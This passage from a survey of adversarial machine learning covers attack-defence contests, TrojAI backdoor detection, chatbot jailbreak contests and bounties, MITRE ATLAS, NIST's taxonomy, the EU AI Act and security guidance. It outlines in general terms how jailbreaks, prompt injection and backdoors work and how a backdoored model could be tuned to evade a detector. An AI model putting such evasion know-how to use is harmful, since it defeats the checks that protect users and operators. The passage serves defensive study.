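The *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), whose organisers included Kurakin, let attacks query the defences. Mądry's group had already gone further by publishing trained networks and inviting anyone to submit altered pictures. Malware-evasion contests, which began in 2019, gave participants malicious programs to disguise while keeping them working. From 2020, other teams could also enter detectors, which they had to submit before the attacks began.

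| Format | Order of moves | What a good score for the defence means |
|---|---|---|
| TREC and ECML/PKDD | Spammers wrote their mail without seeing the filters | The filter works on mail of that kind |
| NIPS 2017 | Both sides submitted by the same deadline | The defence resists attacks prepared on other models |
| Published networks and malware contests | Defenders committed, then attackers worked on the result | Nobody who tried found a way through within the rules |
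| Chatbots in public use | Attackers work on the current version, and the developer may then change it | That version held for that long |

When attackers go second, more attempts can only lower a defence's score, so the score is an upper limit on the defence's security. How close the score is to the defence's true security depends on who took part. Suppose that one contestant in 200 can break a certain defence. A contest with 20 people has about a 10% chance of including such a person, and one with 500 has about a 92% chance, so surviving the smaller contest is very weak evidence that a defence is secure.

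Scoring also affects what attackers learn to do. The phishing contest of 2021, for instance, rewarded using few test submissions rather than speed.

### Programmes with longer funding

Contests last a few months and reward whatever works by the deadline, but US agencies have also funded several years of work on chosen problems. GARD, a programme of the military research agency DARPA, sought defences that hold against broad classes of attack rather than one known method. It supported shared testing software, including Armory and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. These tools make it easy to run published attacks against a new defence, but someone still has to design the adaptive attack, which is tailored to that defence.

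IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started TrojAI to find backdoors hidden in trained models. Teams write a program that examines a network and estimates the probability that it contains a backdoor. NIST then runs the program on networks the teams have not seen. As in the TREC spam track, the people who plant the backdoors do not react to any particular detector. A good score shows that a detector finds the kinds of backdoor the organisers thought to plant. An attacker who had the detector could train a backdoored network until the detector no longer flagged it, much as Carlini and Wagner attacked a classifier and its detector together.

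### Contests on language models

In nearly all language-model contests, attackers act after the defender and see each reply before writing the next prompt. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, visitors attacked chatbots from several companies in short sessions, and judges decided which attempts counted. HackAPrompt, an online contest the same year, asked participants to make a model print an exact phrase, so a program could check the answer without judges. Printing a harmless phrase shows that an injected instruction worked, but it is weak evidence of whether a model would give useful help with a weapon.

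Companies also pay bounties to outsiders who report jailbreaks. A bounty can attract skilled people who would not enter a contest for a small prize, and the developer learns of the weakness before it becomes public. The developer's rules for payment also shape what people look for. For example, Anthropic's rule that a jailbreak must work on all eight set questions gives testers little reason to report one that works on three.

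The results of 2025 and 2026 depended heavily on the attackers' methods. Human attackers outperformed automated search in the contest that accompanied *The Attacker Moves Second*. Anthropic's first classifiers withstood nearly all human attacks but then failed against an automated one. Gray Swan's limit of 15 attempts makes it possible to compare models, but attackers who can open new accounts can make more attempts.

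## Industry practice and government guidance

At the start of 2020, contestants and funded research teams already knew how to attack machine learning systems, but most of the people who ran such systems did not. A Microsoft team interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations, and published the results as *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020).

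### What organisations feared in 2020

Eighteen of the 28 organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Ten worked in cybersecurity, and the others included banks, healthcare organisations and government bodies. All 28 considered the security of their AI systems important, but only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, who worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware, said that adversarial attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

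The paper's introduction reports that 25 of the 28 organizations lacked the right tools to secure their models. Its findings give 22 of 25, leaving out three government bodies that did not answer properly. Both shares are close to 90%, and this is probably the survey behind the "almost 90%" that Anderson quoted in 2021.

Kumar and colleagues also showed each organisation a list of 11 attacks and asked which one would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning, seven an attack that reveals training data, six the theft of a model, and four a model with a hidden backdoor. Two chose adversarial examples, the subject of most research at the time, and nobody chose altered physical objects such as road signs. These answers add up to 29, more than the number of organisations, so the paper must have miscounted. The interviewers thought poisoning might have come first because people remembered Tay, and one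 financial company cited Tay as the kind of failure it feared.

Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries were already hardened against adversarial attacks, since large companies such as Google and Facebook publish them and test their ordinary software. Some cloud customers expected their providers to defend against the attacks.

The sample excluded start-ups and included many security-minded organisations, so businesses in general may have been even less prepared. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a separate study of 72 people who work with machine learning, in which Boenisch and colleagues also found low awareness of the threats and concluded that getting a system to work usually took priority over securing it.

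### From the Threat Matrix to ATLAS

Security analysts already used ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the ways intruders break into ordinary computer networks. Kumar and colleagues asked for a similar catalogue for machine learning, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from 11 organisations including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch.

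Microsoft and MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) borrows the layout of ATT&CK. Each column is a tactic, the attacker's goal at that stage, and the entries under it are techniques for achieving it. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) adds, from the company's own experience, that attackers usually steal a model in order to evade it later, and that they combine methods specific to machine learning with old ones such as phishing. In 2021 more organisations joined, and the matrix became ATLAS, according to a glossary by Yee Wei Law of the University of South Australia.

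Besides the matrix, ATLAS contains case studies that break an attack into steps and give the tactic and technique for each. The entry on Proofpoint's email filter divides Pearce and Landers's attack into roughly four steps. They learned about the system from the scores in returned emails, gained access to the model's outputs by collecting many scores, prepared the attack on a copy of the model, and then evaded the real filter.

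Operators of other filters can use these steps to check where their own systems would have stopped the attack. They can block the first two without knowing any machine learning, because removing the scores from outgoing headers is an ordinary configuration change.

By November 2025 ATLAS listed 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a page by the security vendor Vectra AI that cites MITRE's change log. It had listed 66 techniques a month earlier, but the increase probably reflects MITRE's cataloguing more than the invention of new attacks. An update in February 2026 added more techniques for attacking AI agents.

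### NIST's vocabulary

NIST's draft *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) drew on more than a dozen surveys and papers to define the field's terms and classify the subject into attacks, defences and consequences. Earlier classifications treated consequences as part of the attacker's intent, but Tabassi and colleagues separated them because the damage also depends on the defence and may not be what the attacker wanted.

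The draft took two terms from the Berkeley papers, "causative attack" as a synonym for poisoning and "exploratory attack" for attacks on a trained model. It also listed defensive distillation as a way to make networks more robust, three years after Carlini and Wagner had broken it, though Tabassi and colleagues warned that an attacker could get round such defences by training a substitute model.

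NIST (2023) withdrew the draft in March 2023 and released a rewritten one, AI 100-2, for comment. The final version followed in January 2024. The current edition, the guide by Vassilev and colleagues, came out in March 2025. Its co-authors include Xander Davies, who headed UK AISI's jailbreak testing, and Hyrum Anderson, who in 2021 had described the gap between research and practice.

| Berkeley papers, 2006 to 2011 | NIST's 2025 edition |
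|---|---|
| Causative attack | Training-time attack, chiefly poisoning |
| Exploratory attack | Deployment-time attack, such as evasion |
| Integrity violation | Integrity violation |
| Availability violation | Availability breakdown, which now includes inputs chosen to slow a model down |
| Privacy violation (added in 2011) | Privacy compromise, of the training data or of the model itself |
| Targeted or indiscriminate | No separate axis, though "targeted poisoning" keeps the idea |
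| No equivalent | Misuse, for generative models only |

The 2024 edition called the last category "abuse" and used it for turning AI tools to malicious ends, such as writing phishing emails. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* quotes Vassilev as saying that the team renamed it "misuse" to cover a wider range of exploits. In the 2025 edition, misuse means getting around restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its outputs. Unlike evading a spam filter, jailbreaking a chatbot may produce an accurate answer, so the model has failed only by giving an answer its developer did not want it to give.

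Vassilev and colleagues also added resource control, a capability that the Berkeley papers did not list. An attacker with resource control can alter documents or web pages that a model will read, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. For this and related threats, Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating the model as an untrusted part of the system and designing the rest so that an attacker who controls the model's output can do little harm.

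They acknowledge that the defences guarantee little. Most have been shown to work only in tests, and there are no reliable benchmarks for comparing them. Vassilev has since published a proof, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof shows that a successful prompt always exists but, as NIST noted when announcing it, gives no method for finding one. It therefore does not show whether a jailbreak will take ten minutes or seven hours, which is the difference that matters to an operator.

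### Article 15 and the European standards

NIST's guide is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act is law, and its Article 15 adopts the researchers' terms. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Their technical protections must include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

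The article does not specify an error rate, a size of input change or a test that a system must pass. A network that resists 75% of small changes to its input might or might not comply, depending on what is appropriate for its use. Most providers will also assess their own compliance.

High-risk systems include those that sort job applications, judge creditworthiness or mark exams. The European Commission gives spam filters, with which this research began, as an example of minimal-risk AI, so Article 15 does not apply to them. It also does not apply to chatbots unless someone uses them for a high-risk purpose. However, since August 2025 the Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing.

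Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed it, the National Law Review reported that month. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

A main reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and a provider that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. The two bodies missed their original deadline in 2025. Another European body, ETSI, published security requirements for AI that year, based on a voluntary British code of practice, but providers that follow them are not presumed to comply with the law.

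### Advice from security agencies and OWASP

In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart, CISA, published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation. Much of their advice applies to any software, such as knowing where components come from and planning for incidents, but they also list prompt injection and data poisoning as threats. Later joint guidance covered running AI systems bought from other organizations (2024) and protecting training data (2025), including from poisoning and from concept drift, which can occur without an attacker.

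In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers might never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. It advised them to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its list of common website flaws, published one for language-model applications in 2023. Prompt injection ranks first in the 2025 edition, which also includes poisoning and the leaking of confidential information. Other entries cover flaws in the software around the model, such as passing its output to another program unchecked or giving it more permissions than its task needs. The list is advice for developers, and contributors ranked the entries more by judgement than by counting attacks.

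In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft is nonbinding, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a legal commentary, predicts that regulators and plaintiffs will use it to judge whether an organisation took reasonable care.

### What companies do now

In 2020 Kumar and colleagues knew of only one company, Facebook, with a red team for AI. All the large developers now have one, and many also hire outside testers or pay bounties for jailbreaks. Microsoft's team published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* in 2025, with Kumar as a co-author. One lesson, which would be familiar to the practitioners at the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar, was that attackers don't need to compute gradients to break an AI system.

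The leading developers also publish a report with each major model, which usually includes how often test attacks succeeded. These reports were voluntary at first, but a California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish some information about catastrophic risks. The law does not require any particular jailbreak test. Developers still choose most of the attacks they report, so two companies' figures are rarely comparable.

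Much less is known about the far larger number of organisations that use other companies' models. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* said that 13% of the organisations it studied had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those lacked proper controls on who could access their AI systems. The study covered only organisations that had suffered a data breach, so the 13% cannot be applied to businesses in general. IBM also sells security services, but the 97% still suggests that many of the weaknesses were ordinary security failings.

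Kumar and colleagues had also asked for instructions on what to do during an attack and for ways to investigate it afterwards. More than 400 people discussed both at a NIST workshop in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants said that ordinary monitoring may miss a prompt injection, and that isolating one computer may not stop an agent with access to several services. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because a model can respond differently each time. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its general guide to incident response. The agency is considering one part for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from misuse or malfunction.

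### Whether guidance has reduced attacks

Some evidence suggests that a similar programme worked for ordinary software. In 2002 Microsoft stopped writing new software for two months to fix security flaws, and the resulting practices became its Security Development Lifecycle. Kumar and colleagues report that Windows Vista had 45% fewer reported vulnerabilities than Windows XP, and SQL Server 2005 had 91% fewer than SQL Server 2000. These comparisons are crude because the products also differed in other ways.

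Machine learning lacks even a crude comparison. A flaw in ordinary software usually gets its own number in a public database and disappears when the vendor patches it. Cylance and Proofpoint each had a single flaw recorded this way, but a classifier has countless adversarial examples, and removing one leaves the others. Nobody counts attacks either. In its 2020 announcement, Microsoft reported a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems without giving a number. It also quoted a forecast by the research company Gartner that 30% of AI cyberattacks through 2022 would use poisoned data, stolen models or adversarial examples, but nobody seems to have collected the figures needed to check it.

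The best-documented improvement is that some leading models take longer to jailbreak. There is no evidence that developers strengthened them because of ATLAS, the OWASP list or NIST's guide.

The AI Act may eventually produce some figures on attacks, because it will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Serious incidents are events such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights, so an attack that failed, or that only got a fraudulent application past a classifier, would usually not be counted.
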